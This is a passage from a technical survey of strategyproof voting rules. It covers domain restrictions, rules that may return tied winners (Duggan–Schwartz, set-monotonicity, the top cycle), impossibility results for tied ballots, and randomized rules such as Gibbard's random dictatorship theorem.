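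Moreno extends both theorems, with some exceptions, to people who always want more of every good. In one exception, the possible outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and roughly (0.71, 0.71), where the numbers are amounts of two goods. Nobody with convex preferences who wants more of both goods ranks the third outcome last. Preferences over the three are therefore single-peaked, even though the points do not lie on one line, and a non-dictatorial strategyproof rule exists.

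### Where the equivalence survives

On the unrestricted strict domain, strong monotonicity and strategyproofness are equivalent. Klaus and Bochet give a separate condition on the domain for each direction.

Their first condition ensures that strong monotonicity implies strategyproofness. It requires that whenever a voter can have a ranking that places y above x, she can also have one that places y at the top without moving any alternative from below x to above it. This second ranking replaces the compromise ranking in the original proof.

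Their second condition ensures the converse. It requires that if a voter's ranking changes without raising anything above x, no other alternative is at least as bad as x in the old ranking and at least as good as x in the new one. If the winner changed from x to such an alternative, the voter might have no reason to lie under either ranking, so the rule could be strategyproof without being strongly monotonic. Strict rankings always satisfy this condition.

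Strict single-peaked preferences satisfy both conditions, so the median rule is strongly monotonic on them. A rule that is strongly monotonic and onto therefore need not be dictatorial when preferences are restricted in this way.

The first condition fails if voters care only about distance, so that each voter's peak determines her whole ranking. Suppose voter 1's ranking alone determines which point between 0 and 10 wins. Her peak wins if it is at most 4, and otherwise 7 wins. If her peak is 5, she gains by reporting 4, because 4 is closer to 5 than 7 is. Yet the rule is strongly monotonic. When 7 wins, moving her peak to 4 or below would raise some point above 7. When her peak wins, any change to her ranking raises another point above it.

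The second condition fails for single-peaked preferences on a continuous line if voters may be indifferent between points on opposite sides of their peak. The rule in the earlier example, which places a facility at one of two possible sites, is strategyproof on this domain but not strongly monotonic.

Dasgupta and colleagues had used a different condition in 1979. They call a domain *rich* if, whenever b does not gain on a in moving from one ranking R in the domain to another, R′, the domain also contains a third ranking that raises nothing above a compared with R and nothing above b compared with R′. This third ranking again serves as the compromise ranking, so strong monotonicity implies strategyproofness. The single-peaked domain is rich, and so is the domain of usual preferences over bundles of goods. The domain is not rich when it consists of all preferences in which a person's valuation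 of a public good never depends on how much money she has. Klaus and Bochet show that neither their first condition nor richness implies the other.

Le Breton and Zaporozhets show that individual and group strategyproofness are equivalent under a condition slightly stronger than Klaus and Bochet's first. In the new ranking, y must be the only favourite, and x must be strictly above everything it was previously level with or above. The single-peaked domain meets this condition, so the equivalence does not require a dictator.

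When preferences are *separable*, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue does not depend on the others, voters can sometimes gain by lying together even though none can gain by lying alone. Suppose three neighbours vote separately on three projects, and each project goes ahead if a majority supports it. Each neighbour values her own project at 3 and each of the other two at −1. Nobody can gain by lying alone, because an extra vote on a project can only help the side it supports. If everyone is honest, each project gets one vote and none goes ahead. If all three vote for everything, all the projects go ahead and each neighbour gains 1.

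## Rules that may return several tied winners

Many critics of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would rather give up resoluteness, the assumption that a rule always names exactly one winner, than restrict the preferences voters can have. Peter Gärdenfors called resoluteness "a rather restrictive and unnatural assumption" in 1976, and Jerry Kelly called it unreasonable a year later. Alan Taylor wrote in his 2005 book on manipulation that if the theorem has a weakness, it is this assumption.

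Critics of requiring a single winner mainly object that it is unfair. As shown in the discussion of majority rule, no resolute rule for two alternatives is both anonymous and neutral if the number of voters is even. Suppose voter 1 prefers a to b and voter 2 prefers b to a. Swapping the names of the alternatives has the same effect as swapping the ballots, so a neutral rule would have to change the winner and an anonymous rule would have to keep it. The same problem arises when three voters have the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, because renaming a as b, b as c and c as a only changes which voter casts which ballot.

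One argument for single-winner rules is that somebody has to take office in the end. Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, accepts that a single winner is a sensible practical requirement, but argues that it is a mistake to insist that the rankings alone determine who it is. A coin, a chair or a second vote can break the tie. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, give American examples: officials sometimes settle tied state elections by lot, and the vice president breaks ties in the Senate. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, say that when the House of Representatives had to choose the president in 1824, its choice surprised some voters more than others.

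Allowing ties can help only if voters are unsure how the ties will be broken. If they know in advance that every tie will be broken alphabetically, the rule and the tie-break together form a resolute rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

### Comparing sets of winners

An irresolute rule assigns a non-empty set of winners to every profile. Voters still submit rankings of single alternatives, for now strict ones, and a ranking doesn't settle every choice between sets. A voter whose ranking is a b c prefers {a} to {b}, but whether she prefers {b} to {a, c} depends on how she expects the tie between a and c to end. To say what counts as manipulation, we need a way of comparing sets. Three are common:

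- By *Kelly's comparison*, a voter prefers X to Y if every member of X is at least as good for her as every member of Y, and some member of X is better than some member of Y.
- An *optimist* prefers X to Y if she prefers the best member of X to the best member of Y.
- A *pessimist* prefers X to Y if she prefers the worst member of X to the worst member of Y.

For a voter with the ranking a b c, they judge some changes differently:

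| Change in the winning set | Kelly | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} to {a} | gain | no difference | gain |
| {b} to {a, b} | gain | gain | no difference |
| {b} to {a, c} | not comparable | gain | loss |
| {a, b, c} to {a, b} | not comparable | no difference | gain |

When voters' rankings are strict, Kelly's comparison cannot order two sets that share two or more alternatives. With three alternatives, it orders 14 of the 21 pairs of different sets. A rule is *Kelly-strategyproof* if no voter can get a set she prefers in this sense by submitting a false ranking. Every gain by Kelly's comparison is also a gain for an optimist or a pessimist, so a rule that neither of them can manipulate is Kelly-strategyproof. However, an optimist or a pessimist can manipulate some Kelly-strategyproof rules.

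Kelly's comparison suits voters who have no idea how ties will be broken. Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018), in *Voting with Ties*, also connect it to lotteries with unknown probabilities. A voter gains in Kelly's sense exactly when, for any utilities consistent with her ranking, every lottery over the new winners gives her a higher expected utility than every lottery over the old ones.

Plurality violates even this weak condition. In the five-voter example, a and b both win if there is no tie-break. If voter 5, whose true ranking is c b a, submits b c a instead, b wins alone. She prefers {b} to {a, b} because b is at least as good as both members of {a, b} and better than a. The Borda count also violates the condition. In the first section's Borda example, a voter with the ranking a b c who submits a c b now changes the outcome from {b} to {a, b}, which she prefers. Brandt lists Copeland's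 rule and plurality with a runoff among the other well-known rules that fail.

### The Duggan–Schwartz theorem

Several theorems extend the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to irresolute rules, and Endriss describes the one by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz as the most important by common opinion. It uses optimists and pessimists:

> Suppose there are at least three alternatives and every profile of strict rankings is possible. Then no rule that returns a non-empty set of winners meets all four of these conditions:
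>
> 1. No optimist or pessimist can ever gain by submitting a false ranking.
> 2. Every alternative is among the winners at some profile.
> 3. There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose favourite always wins alone.
> 4. There is only one winner whenever all voters but one submit the same ranking, with x first and y second, and the remaining voter submits either that ranking or the same one with x and y exchanged.

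Duggan and Schwartz call the last condition *residual resoluteness*. It forbids ties only where the electorate is almost unanimous, which usually seems a mild requirement, though they admit it is restrictive with two voters.

Duggan and Schwartz state the first condition in terms of expected utility. A change of winners counts as a gain if, for every lottery over the old winners and every lottery over the new ones, some utility function that fits the voter's ranking makes the new lottery better. They show that this definition is equivalent to the condition about optimists and pessimists. Earlier theorems by Zeckhauser, Gibbard and Feldman assumed that all voters expect the same lottery, but their theorem allows voters to disagree about the probabilities to any extent.

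Textbooks usually give a shorter version without residual resoluteness:

> Suppose there are at least three alternatives and each of them wins alone at some profile of strict rankings. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

A voter whose favourite is always among the winners is a *weak dictator*, or *nominator*. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows because a resolute rule always picks a single winner, so optimists and pessimists rank the outcomes in the same way and a weak dictator is a dictator.

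### Why there is a weak dictator

Duggan and Schwartz build a collective ranking from contests between pairs of alternatives, as Gibbard did, and apply a relative of Arrow's theorem. We can also argue directly, along the lines of the earlier proof about infinite electorates. Take three alternatives (any others go to the bottom of the ballots) and a rule that satisfies the assumptions of the shorter version. Three facts follow from them:

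- If x wins alone and a voter changes to a ballot with x first, x still wins alone. Otherwise a pessimist for whom the new ballot is honest would go back to the old one.
- If x wins alone and a voter ranks it last, nothing she submits changes the result. Otherwise an optimist would gain.
- If x is among the winners and a voter ranks it last, it stays among them whatever she submits. Otherwise a pessimist would gain.

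Call a group *decisive* if any alternative that all its members rank first wins alone. By the first fact, the whole electorate is decisive.

We now prove a lemma. If a wins alone when the members of a group G rank the alternatives a c b and everyone else ranks them c a b, then a wins alone whenever all of G rank it first. Suppose the voters outside G change to c b a one at a time. Alternative c cannot become a winner, because an optimist making that change would then gain. Alternative b cannot become a winner either. The members of G rank b last, so b would remain a winner if they all moved c to the top, but then everyone would rank c first and c would have to win alone. So a still wins alone, and the voters outside G now rank it last. By the first two facts, a then continues to win alone as long as all of G rank it first, however the others vote.

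*Without a weak dictator, everyone except any one voter is a decisive group.* If voter 1 is not a weak dictator, some alternative, say c, loses at a profile where she ranks it first. It still loses if the others move it to the bottom, since otherwise a pessimist who honestly ranks it last would return to her old ballot. It also loses however voter 1 orders the other two alternatives, since otherwise an optimist could gain. Now let the others rank a first and c last. If voter 1 also ranks a first, a wins alone. If she changes to c a b, c loses as before, and b cannot win because a pessimist could go back and get a. So a wins alone, and it still does if the others change to a c b. By the lemma, the others can impose a, and in the same way b. When they impose b against a ballot with a first, voter 1's favourite, a, loses, so the same argument with a in place of c shows that they can impose c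 too.

*The voters shared by two decisive groups are decisive.* Let A and B be decisive. As in the earlier proof, suppose the voters in both groups rank the alternatives a b c, those only in A rank them b c a, those only in B rank them c a b, and everyone else ranks them c b a. If c were a winner, it would remain one after the voters in both groups moved b to the top, because they rank c last. Then all of A would rank b first, and b would win alone, so c loses. Similarly, if b were a winner, it would remain one after the voters only in B moved a to the top, because they rank b last. Then all of B would rank a first, and a would win alone, so b loses. Alternative a therefore wins alone. It still does after every voter moves b to the bottom, because each voter whose ballot changes had a either first or last. The shared voters now rank the alternatives a c b, and everyone else ranks them c a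 b. By the lemma, the shared voters can impose a. Since a was arbitrary, they are decisive.

We can now start with the groups that leave out one voter each and remove voters until a single voter is decisive. But the group of everyone except her is also decisive, and she and the others cannot both get their way when they disagree. So there must be a weak dictator.

### The rule that returns every favourite

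The theorem can guarantee only a weak dictator, because the *omninomination rule* satisfies its conditions and makes every voter a weak dictator. This rule returns every alternative that at least one voter ranks first. An optimist cannot gain by misreporting, since her favourite is always among the winners. A pessimist can change only her own nomination. If everyone shares her favourite, it wins alone. Otherwise, the worst winner is someone else's nominee, which she cannot remove. The rule treats all voters and all alternatives alike, and any alternative can win alone.

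The omninomination rule fails only residual resoluteness. When everyone ranks x first except one voter who ranks y first, both win. Duggan and Schwartz show that if even two winners are allowed in such cases, a rule can satisfy all their other conditions. One such rule returns the favourites of voters 1 and 2 and ignores everyone else.

The rule can return a candidate whom almost every voter ranks last. If 999,999 voters rank a first and z last, and one voter ranks z first, the rule returns {a, z}, and an even lottery would then give z a one-in-two chance of winning. Nehring (2000), in *Monotonicity implies generalized strategy-proofness for correspondences*, observes that counting the winners can understate the problem, because even a small set may contain winners that differ enormously in value to each voter.

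### Set-monotonicity

The assumption about pessimists and optimists is also questionable. Brandt and Lederer point out that the best-known impossibility theorems for irresolute rules, including this one, assume that a voter with the ranking a b c will manipulate a rule to change the outcome from {a, c} to {b}. A pessimist would, but perhaps no actual voter thinks that way. Duggan and Schwartz themselves note that their theorem depends on this assumption. Suppose a change counts as manipulation only if a single utility function makes it profitable for all lotteries over the old and new winners, which amounts to Kelly's comparison. Then, with three voters and three alternatives, the rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, and all three alternatives otherwise, meets all their conditions.

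In 1977, Kelly and Salvador Barberà had independently proved impossibility theorems for cautious comparisons of this kind. But they also required a rule's choices from every set of alternatives to follow from a single collective preference relation, a condition that rules out most rules before anyone lies. Both left open whether rules that violate it could do better. Brandt's answer is that they can, and his proof carries the Muller–Satterthwaite idea over to sets. The condition he uses is *set-monotonicity*:

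> If a voter moves a losing alternative down one place in her ranking, the set of winners stays the same.

As with down-monotonicity, a large change can be broken into small ones, so the winning set stays the same whenever ballots change without any alternative rising above any winner. Voters may reorder the losers and move them below winners, but they may not change the order of two winners, since one would then rise above the other. When there is only one winner, this condition is strong monotonicity.

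Brandt proves that every set-monotonic rule is Kelly-strategyproof. Suppose a voter's honest ranking Q leads to the winning set X and a false ranking Q′ leads to Y, which she prefers to X by Kelly's comparison. Let w be the member of Y ranked lowest in Q. She likes every member of Y at least as much as every member of X, so each member of X is either w or below w in Q.

As in the resolute case, the proof uses a third ranking, R. It lists w and everything above w in Q first, in the order of Q′, and then everything below w in Q, in the order of Q. For example, if Q is a b c d, Q′ is d b a c, X is {c, d} and Y is {a, b}, then w is b and R is b a c d.

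- From Q to R, nothing rises above a member of X. The lower part has not changed, and if w belongs to X, the whole lower part is still below it. So X wins when she submits R.
- From Q′ to R, nothing rises above a member of Y. All of Y lies in the upper part, which keeps the order of Q′, while the alternatives in the lower part can only have sunk. So Y wins when she submits R.

The rule cannot return both sets, so no such manipulation exists. The argument extends to groups whose members all prefer the new set, and to any domain that contains R whenever it contains Q and Q′, but Nehring notes that the single-peaked domain lacks some rankings that lie between two of its members.

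The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose a rule for four alternatives rejects the plurality winner, breaking ties alphabetically, and returns the other three. Any two different outcomes share two alternatives, so no voter can compare them, and this absurd rule is Kelly-strategyproof. Brandt uses such examples to argue that Kelly-strategyproofness has no natural necessary conditions when ballots are strict.

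Nehring had earlier proved a similar theorem with a different extension of strong monotonicity, which applies to each winner separately: if x is among the winners and nothing rises above x on any ballot, x remains among them. Under this condition, no voter can get a new set of winners that are all strictly better than all the old ones. But no *Condorcet extension* (a rule that elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one) can satisfy it, for the same reason that a strongly monotonic rule cannot always elect a majority's first choice. With the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, any winner would have to remain one after a swap that makes another alternative the Condorcet winner. Set-monotonicity avoids this conflict. If all three alternatives win before the swap, there is no losing alternative to move, so the condition does not restrict which alternatives win afterward.

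### Rules that pass

Brandt shows that a rule is set-monotonic if raising a winner never makes it lose and deleting a loser from every ballot never changes the winning set. To see why, suppose a voter moves a loser y down one place. Then y still loses, because otherwise moving it back up would turn a winner into a loser. Since the old and new ballots are identical once we delete y, the winning set must be the same before and after the move.

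Several rules satisfy set-monotonicity. The *Pareto rule* returns every alternative except those to which all voters prefer some other alternative. In the five-voter example, it returns all three. The omninomination rule satisfies the condition too. So do some Condorcet extensions, which return smaller sets:

- The *top cycle* is the smallest non-empty set whose members all beat every alternative outside it in majority votes.
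- The *minimal covering set* is defined for an odd number of voters as the smallest set such that, for every alternative y outside it, some member beats both y and every member that y beats.
- The *bipartisan set* comes from a game between two parties. Each picks an alternative, and the party whose alternative would win a majority vote against the other's wins the game. With an odd number of voters, the game has a single equilibrium, in which both parties choose at random. The bipartisan set contains the alternatives that they choose with positive probability.

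In the five-voter example, all three return only b, the Condorcet winner. They can differ when there is a cycle. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives a b c d, b c d a and c d a b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, so the top cycle contains all four, even though everyone prefers c to d. The other two rules return {a, b, c}, excluding d because c beats both d and a, the only alternative that d beats. In the parties' game, each of the remaining three has probability one third.

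These rules also resist manipulation by abstention. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with enough voters and alternatives, every resolute Condorcet extension sometimes gives a voter a better result for not voting. Brandt shows that this never happens with the Condorcet extensions on his list if voters use Kelly's comparison.

### What Kelly-strategyproofness leaves unprotected

The top cycle has no weak dictator, and every alternative can win alone. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem therefore implies that some optimist or pessimist can manipulate it. With the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, all three alternatives win. If the first voter submits b a c instead, b beats both rivals and wins alone. A pessimistic first voter gains, because c, their last choice, can no longer win. This is not a gain under Kelly's comparison, because a, their first choice, might also have won before.

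If an even lottery settles ties, many voters who are neither optimists nor pessimists would take this opportunity to lie. Suppose the first voter values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0. Her expected utility is about 0.63 if she votes honestly and 0.9 if she lies. Kelly-strategyproofness therefore protects a rule from manipulation only to the extent that voters know nothing about the tie-break or refuse to act on what they know.

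*Fishburn's comparison* ranks slightly more pairs of sets than Kelly's. Under it, a voter prefers a new set of winners to the old one if every alternative added is at least as good as all the old winners, every alternative removed is at least as bad as all the new winners, and at least one of these comparisons is strict. For example, a voter who ranks a above b above c prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c}, a pair that Kelly's comparison does not rank. Brandt and colleagues show that Fishburn's comparison suits voters who know that a chair will break ties by a fixed ranking of the alternatives but do not know the ranking.

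Fewer rules are strategyproof by Fishburn's comparison. With strict ballots, the Pareto rule, the omninomination rule and the top cycle still are, but the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are not. Brandt and Lederer prove that the top cycle is the only rule that is strategyproof in this sense and meets three conditions: it depends only on the margin of every majority contest, it gives the same result if we copy the whole electorate several times, and it returns each non-empty set of alternatives at some profile. They describe this as turning the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility into a characterisation of one good rule.

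The top cycle's main flaw is that it may include an alternative like d even though everyone prefers the same other alternative to it. Brandt and Lederer consider this tolerable because most real elections have a Condorcet winner, which then wins alone. The top cycle depends only on which alternative wins each majority contest. With at least five alternatives and seven voters, no such rule is both strategyproof by Fishburn's comparison and *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that it never returns an alternative that the Pareto rule would exclude.

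How voters compare sets also matters on restricted domains. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) studies single-dipped preferences on a line, where a resolute strategyproof rule must pick one of the two ends. If the rule instead picks an interval of fixed length, it can still pick only the intervals at the two ends when voters compare intervals in the standard way. But if voters compare two intervals only when all reasonable comparisons agree, an interval in the middle can win, because a voter may be unable to compare the two extreme ones.

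### Tied ballots bring the impossibilities back

Most of these positive results need strict ballots. If voters may rank alternatives as equal, no Condorcet extension for three or more alternatives is Kelly-strategyproof in general. Brandt's proof for three alternatives uses nine voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | (b c) a |
| 2 | (a c) b |
| 2 | (a b) c |
| 1 | c a b |
| 1 | a b c |
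| 1 | b c a |

At least one alternative must win, so suppose b does, perhaps tied with others. The profile is symmetric among the three alternatives, so the same argument works for a and c. Now let the two voters with the ranking (a c) b submit a c b instead, one after the other. After both changes, a beats b by four to three and c by five to four, so a wins alone. If b drops out of the winning set after the first change, the first voter gains, because she has removed her least favourite alternative and likes the other two equally. If b drops out only after the second change, the second voter gains in the same way. Both voters can pretend to prefer a to c without losing anything, which strict ballots would not allow.

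Allan Feldman showed in 1979 that the Pareto rule remains Kelly-strategyproof even when ballots contain ties. With such ballots, the rule excludes an alternative if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It is not strategyproof by Fishburn's comparison, however. Using a SAT solver, Brandt, Saile and Stricker found that *with at least three alternatives and three voters, no anonymous, Pareto-optimal rule is strategyproof by Fishburn's comparison when ballots may contain ties.* The result also holds when an even lottery chooses among the tied winners.

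The smallest case allows about 3.3 × 10³⁸⁴ anonymous rules. The proof uses 21 profiles, and a further computation showed that no proof of this kind can use fewer than 19. A proof assistant has checked every step. If the rule must also be neutral, two voters and three profiles are enough:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c | b a c |
| 2 | a b c | (b c) a |
| 3 | a (b c) | (b c) a |

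At profile 1, c loses because everyone prefers b to it, and by symmetry a and b both win. At profile 2, c loses again, because b is better for voter 1 and equally good for voter 2. If only a won there, voter 2 could submit b a c and get {a, b}, which she prefers. If only b won, voter 2 could manipulate the rule at profile 1 by submitting (b c) a. So a and b both win at profile 2.

At profile 3, b and c either both win or both lose, by symmetry. If both win, voter 1 can submit a b c and get {a, b}, which Fishburn's comparison ranks above both {b, c} and {a, b, c}. If both lose, a wins alone, and voter 1 can manipulate the rule at profile 2 by submitting a (b c). The rule can therefore be manipulated in either case. The Pareto rule returns {a, b, c} at profile 3, but getting {a, b} instead does not count as a manipulation under Kelly's comparison, because a voter cannot compare the two sets.

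Later work asks what tied ballots do to Kelly-strategyproof rules more generally. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, look at rules that use different kinds of information. A rule is *rank-based* if it depends only on how often each alternative occupies each position, as plurality does. It is *support-based* if it depends only on how many voters prefer x to y for each pair x and y. A *Condorcet loser* is an alternative that loses every majority contest. With their results and the earlier ones, the picture for ballots that may contain ties is this:

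| Kind of rule | If it is Kelly-strategyproof | Number of alternatives and voters |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal, rank-based | no such rule exists | at least 4 and 3, or at least 5 and 2 |
| Pareto-optimal, support-based | every voter is a nominator | at least 3 alternatives |
| Pareto-optimal, depends only on majority margins | no such rule exists | at least 3 and 3 |
| Depends only on who wins each majority contest, and each alternative can win alone | no such rule exists | at least 3 and 3 |
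| Condorcet extension | no such rule exists | at least 3 and 4 |
| Never elects a Condorcet loser, and each alternative can win alone | no such rule exists | at least 3 and 4 |

A nominator is now a voter who always has at least one of her tied favourites among the winners. If every voter is a nominator, a large electorate with varied tastes will usually produce many tied winners. The result in the last row covers a much broader class of rules than the others because it assumes neither anonymity nor neutrality.

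With strict ballots, the restrictions on rank-based and support-based rules no longer apply. For example, one rule returns the unanimous favourite if there is one, and otherwise the alternatives with the most and the second most first places, including any that tie for second. This rule is rank-based, Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof, and no voter is a nominator. At the other extreme, the impossibilities found by computer also no longer hold if every voter sorts the alternatives into just two classes, good and bad. Approval voting is then anonymous, Pareto-optimal and strategyproof by both Kelly's and Fishburn's comparisons.

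Between these extremes, a rule that is indecisive at one profile tends to be indecisive at others. Brandt and colleagues study anonymous, Pareto-optimal and Kelly-strategyproof rules for ballots with ties. They prove that if such a rule ever fails to make an alternative the sole winner when all but five voters rank it alone at the top, then any five voters who submit the same ballot can always get at least one of their favourites into the winning set. Some rules of this kind do not give single voters this power. A group of more than half the voters always has it, but nobody has determined how much smaller a group can be and still have it under every such rule.

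## Rules that return a lottery or a whole ranking

A rule that returns tied winners needs something outside the rule to choose among them. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, argues that it makes no sense to ask whether voters can manipulate such a rule without considering how ties are broken. If chance breaks them, the complete procedure assigns each profile a *lottery*, which is a list of each alternative's probability of winning.

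A ranking alone does not settle which of two lotteries a voter prefers. If her ranking is a b c, she may or may not prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c. Economists usually assume that she has a utility for each alternative and wants the highest expected utility. A utility function *fits* a ranking if it gives higher utilities to higher-ranked alternatives. Since ballots contain only rankings, Gibbard requires honesty to be optimal for all of these functions:

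A rule that returns lotteries is strategyproof if no voter can raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utility function fits her true ranking.

Equivalently, her honest ballot must maximise her chance of getting her favourite, her chance of getting one of her top two, and so on down the ranking. Plurality with a coin toss for ties fails this test, because voter 5 in the five-voter example can turn an even chance of a or b into a certain win for b.

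### Gibbard's theorem about lotteries

Two simple strategyproof rules use a lottery. The first picks a ballot at random and elects its top alternative. The second picks two alternatives at random and elects the one that a majority of ballots rank higher. In the five-voter example, b beats both rivals and c beats a, so the second rule elects b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. A false ballot doesn't affect which pair is drawn and can only hurt the voter in the majority vote. But under this rule, even an alternative that everyone ranks first loses a third of the time, because it isn't always in the pair.

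Gibbard proved that all strategyproof rules resemble these two:

With strict rankings, every strategyproof rule that returns lotteries is a probability mixture of *unilateral* rules, where only one voter can affect the result, and *duple* rules, where only two fixed alternatives can win.

A probability mixture chooses one rule from a list, with probabilities that do not depend on the ballots, and then applies it.

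The proof considers a voter who swaps two adjacent alternatives, x and y, on her ballot. The total probability of the alternatives above them cannot change. If it did, a voter who valued those alternatives at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0 would gain by submitting one of the two ballots when the other was honest. The same argument applies to any set of alternatives that fills the top places on both ballots, so every alternative except x and y keeps its probability. The swap can only move probability between x and y, and only towards the one that rises. Under a resolute rule, swapping two losers therefore changes nothing, which is the requirement that made strong monotonicity so demanding.

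When a voter swaps x and y, the amount of probability that moves between them depends on the other voters only through their own preferences between x and y. To see why, suppose another voter swaps a different pair. At least one of x and y, say y, is not in that pair, so the other voter's swap does not change y's probability, either before or after the first voter swaps x and y. The first voter's swap therefore changes y's probability by the same amount whether or not the other voter has swapped. Gibbard then shows that this amount is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on how all the voters order x and y, which gives the duple rules, and one that depends only on the ballot of the voter making the swap, which gives the unilateral rules.

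This gives another proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a mixture elects an alternative with certainty at a given profile, every rule in the mixture must elect that alternative there. A resolute, strategyproof rule is therefore itself unilateral or duple. If it has three or more possible winners, it cannot be duple, so only one voter can affect the result, and that voter is a dictator.

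If ballots may contain ties, some strategyproof rules are not mixtures of this kind. A serial dictatorship is one example, because a second voter can affect the outcome, but only by choosing among the alternatives the first voter ties for first place. Gibbard points out that the exception is minor, since every strategyproof rule still coincides with such a mixture whenever nobody submits a tie.

### Drawing a ballot from a hat

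Suppose a rule must also be Pareto-optimal, meaning that an alternative has no chance of winning if everyone prefers the same other alternative to it. With at least three alternatives, this excludes every duple rule from the mixture, because all voters might prefer a third alternative to both members of the pair. Each unilateral rule must also be a dictatorship. If the voter who controls it prefers x to y, the others might all agree with her, and then y could not win. Since the rule doesn't depend on the others' ballots, y also cannot win when they disagree with her.

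Only *random dictatorships* remain, in which each voter has a fixed probability of being the dictator and the chosen voter's favourite wins. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) states it with unanimity in place of Pareto optimality and extends it to lotteries over sets of alternatives. If the rule must also be anonymous, every voter has the same probability, which is equivalent to drawing a ballot from a hat.

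In the five-voter example, this rule elects a and b with probability 2/5 each and c with probability 1/5. If voter 5 puts b first instead of c, she moves probability 1/5 from c to b, which she likes less, and a's chance stays the same. Her vote for c was wasted under plurality, but under this rule her vote always adds 1/5 to the chance of the candidate she puts first, so she has no reason to abandon her favourite or to guess how the others will vote.

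The rule is also anonymous and neutral, which no resolute rule can be when two voters disagree about two alternatives. And it limits the influence of tiny minorities. If one voter in a million ranks z first and the rest rank it last, z wins with probability one in a million, whereas under the omninomination rule it could win with probability one half.

Still, z has a chance of winning. In the five-voter example, a wins with probability 2/5 although three voters rank it last. The rule also depends only on each voter's first choice. If a hundred voters each have a different favourite and all rank the same other candidate second, that candidate never wins.

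This neglect of compromises can make everyone worse off. Suppose one voter's ranking is a b c and another's is c b a, and each values her favourite at 1, b at 0.9 and her last choice at 0. Drawing a ballot at random gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while electing b for certain would give each 0.9. They can ensure that b wins by both ranking it first, although neither would gain by doing so alone. So strategyproofness does not imply group-strategyproofness for lotteries, although it does for resolute rules.

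A rule is *Pareto-optimal ex ante* if no other lottery is ever better for every voter than the one it returns. Gibbard proved that with at least three alternatives, every strategyproof rule with this property is an ordinary dictatorship. Under any other random dictatorship, at least two voters could be drawn, and if all voters like a compromise well enough, they would all prefer getting it for certain to the random draw. Gibbard concluded that all mixtures of unilateral and duple rules are "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

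### Voters with a clear favourite

Gibbard's definition requires a rule to protect voters whatever their utility functions. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) asks what becomes possible if a rule only has to protect voters whose utility functions belong to a given set. Let u(1) be a voter's utility for her favourite, u(2) for her second choice, and so on.

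One of Lederer's rules elects an alternative for certain if all but k voters, or more, rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot. Take five voters and k = 1. Suppose three voters rank b first, one ranks a first, and the last voter's ranking is c b a. If she is honest, b wins with probability 3/5 and the others with 1/5 each. If she votes for b, it wins for certain. She loses 1/5 of a chance of c but also escapes 1/5 of a chance of a, so honesty is best if c is better than b by at least as much as b is better than a. In general, the rule is strategyproof exactly for voters with

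u(1) − u(2) ≥ k × [u(2) − u(m)].

Another rule elects any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first, and otherwise chooses with equal probability among the alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. Voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences if the utility gap between their first and second choices is at least the sum of the gaps between their second choice and each lower alternative. With five alternatives, if the lower four are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, the favourite must be worth at least 9. Lederer proves that rules based only on how many voters rank each alternative in each position cannot do much better.

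Electing the Condorcet winner is harder. With four or more alternatives and five, seven, or nine or more voters, no strategyproof rule elects the Condorcet winner with certainty whenever there is one. This is true even if all voters are known to assign the same values to their first choice, second choice and so on. With three alternatives it is possible if u(2) lies exactly halfway between u(1) and u(3). The rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each alternative probability 1/3. Each voter values this lottery as much as her second choice, so she gains from ending a cycle only if her favourite becomes the Condorcet winner, and from creating a cycle only if her last choice was the Condorcet winner. She can't do either by misreporting her ranking, because she already ranks her favourite first and her last choice last.

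Gibbard's result returns when voters are nearly indifferent between their top two alternatives. Suppose they value their top three at 1, 0.99 and 0. A Pareto-optimal rule that is strategyproof for them can guarantee a probability of at most about 82% to an alternative that four in five voters rank first, and choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter already gives it 80%. The random dictatorship theorem needs only two types of voters: those who care about almost nothing but their favourite, and those who are almost indifferent between their top two but much prefer both to the rest.

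So the escape depends on an assumption that nobody can check from the ballots. The assumption may be reasonable when the alternatives are very different, but an election with two similar candidates is likely to include voters who like both almost equally.

### Plans that depend on uncertain events

People sometimes disagree about probabilities as well as outcomes. In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) consider rules that choose an *act*, a plan that names an outcome for each state of the world. In their example, two councillors, Ann and Bob, must choose one of four sites for an airport and can let the choice depend on which of two horses wins a race. There are 16 acts, such as "site a if horse 1 wins, site b if horse 2 wins".

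The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because it assumes that voters may rank the 16 acts in any order. Here their rankings must follow from how much they value each site and how likely they think each horse is to win. Several strategyproof rules without a dictator exist:

- Ann chooses the site if horse 1 wins, and Bob chooses if horse 2 wins.
- Ann chooses the site if the horse she thinks more likely to win does so, and Bob chooses otherwise.
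- Ann has horse 1 and Bob has horse 2, but they exchange horses if each thinks the other's is more likely to win.

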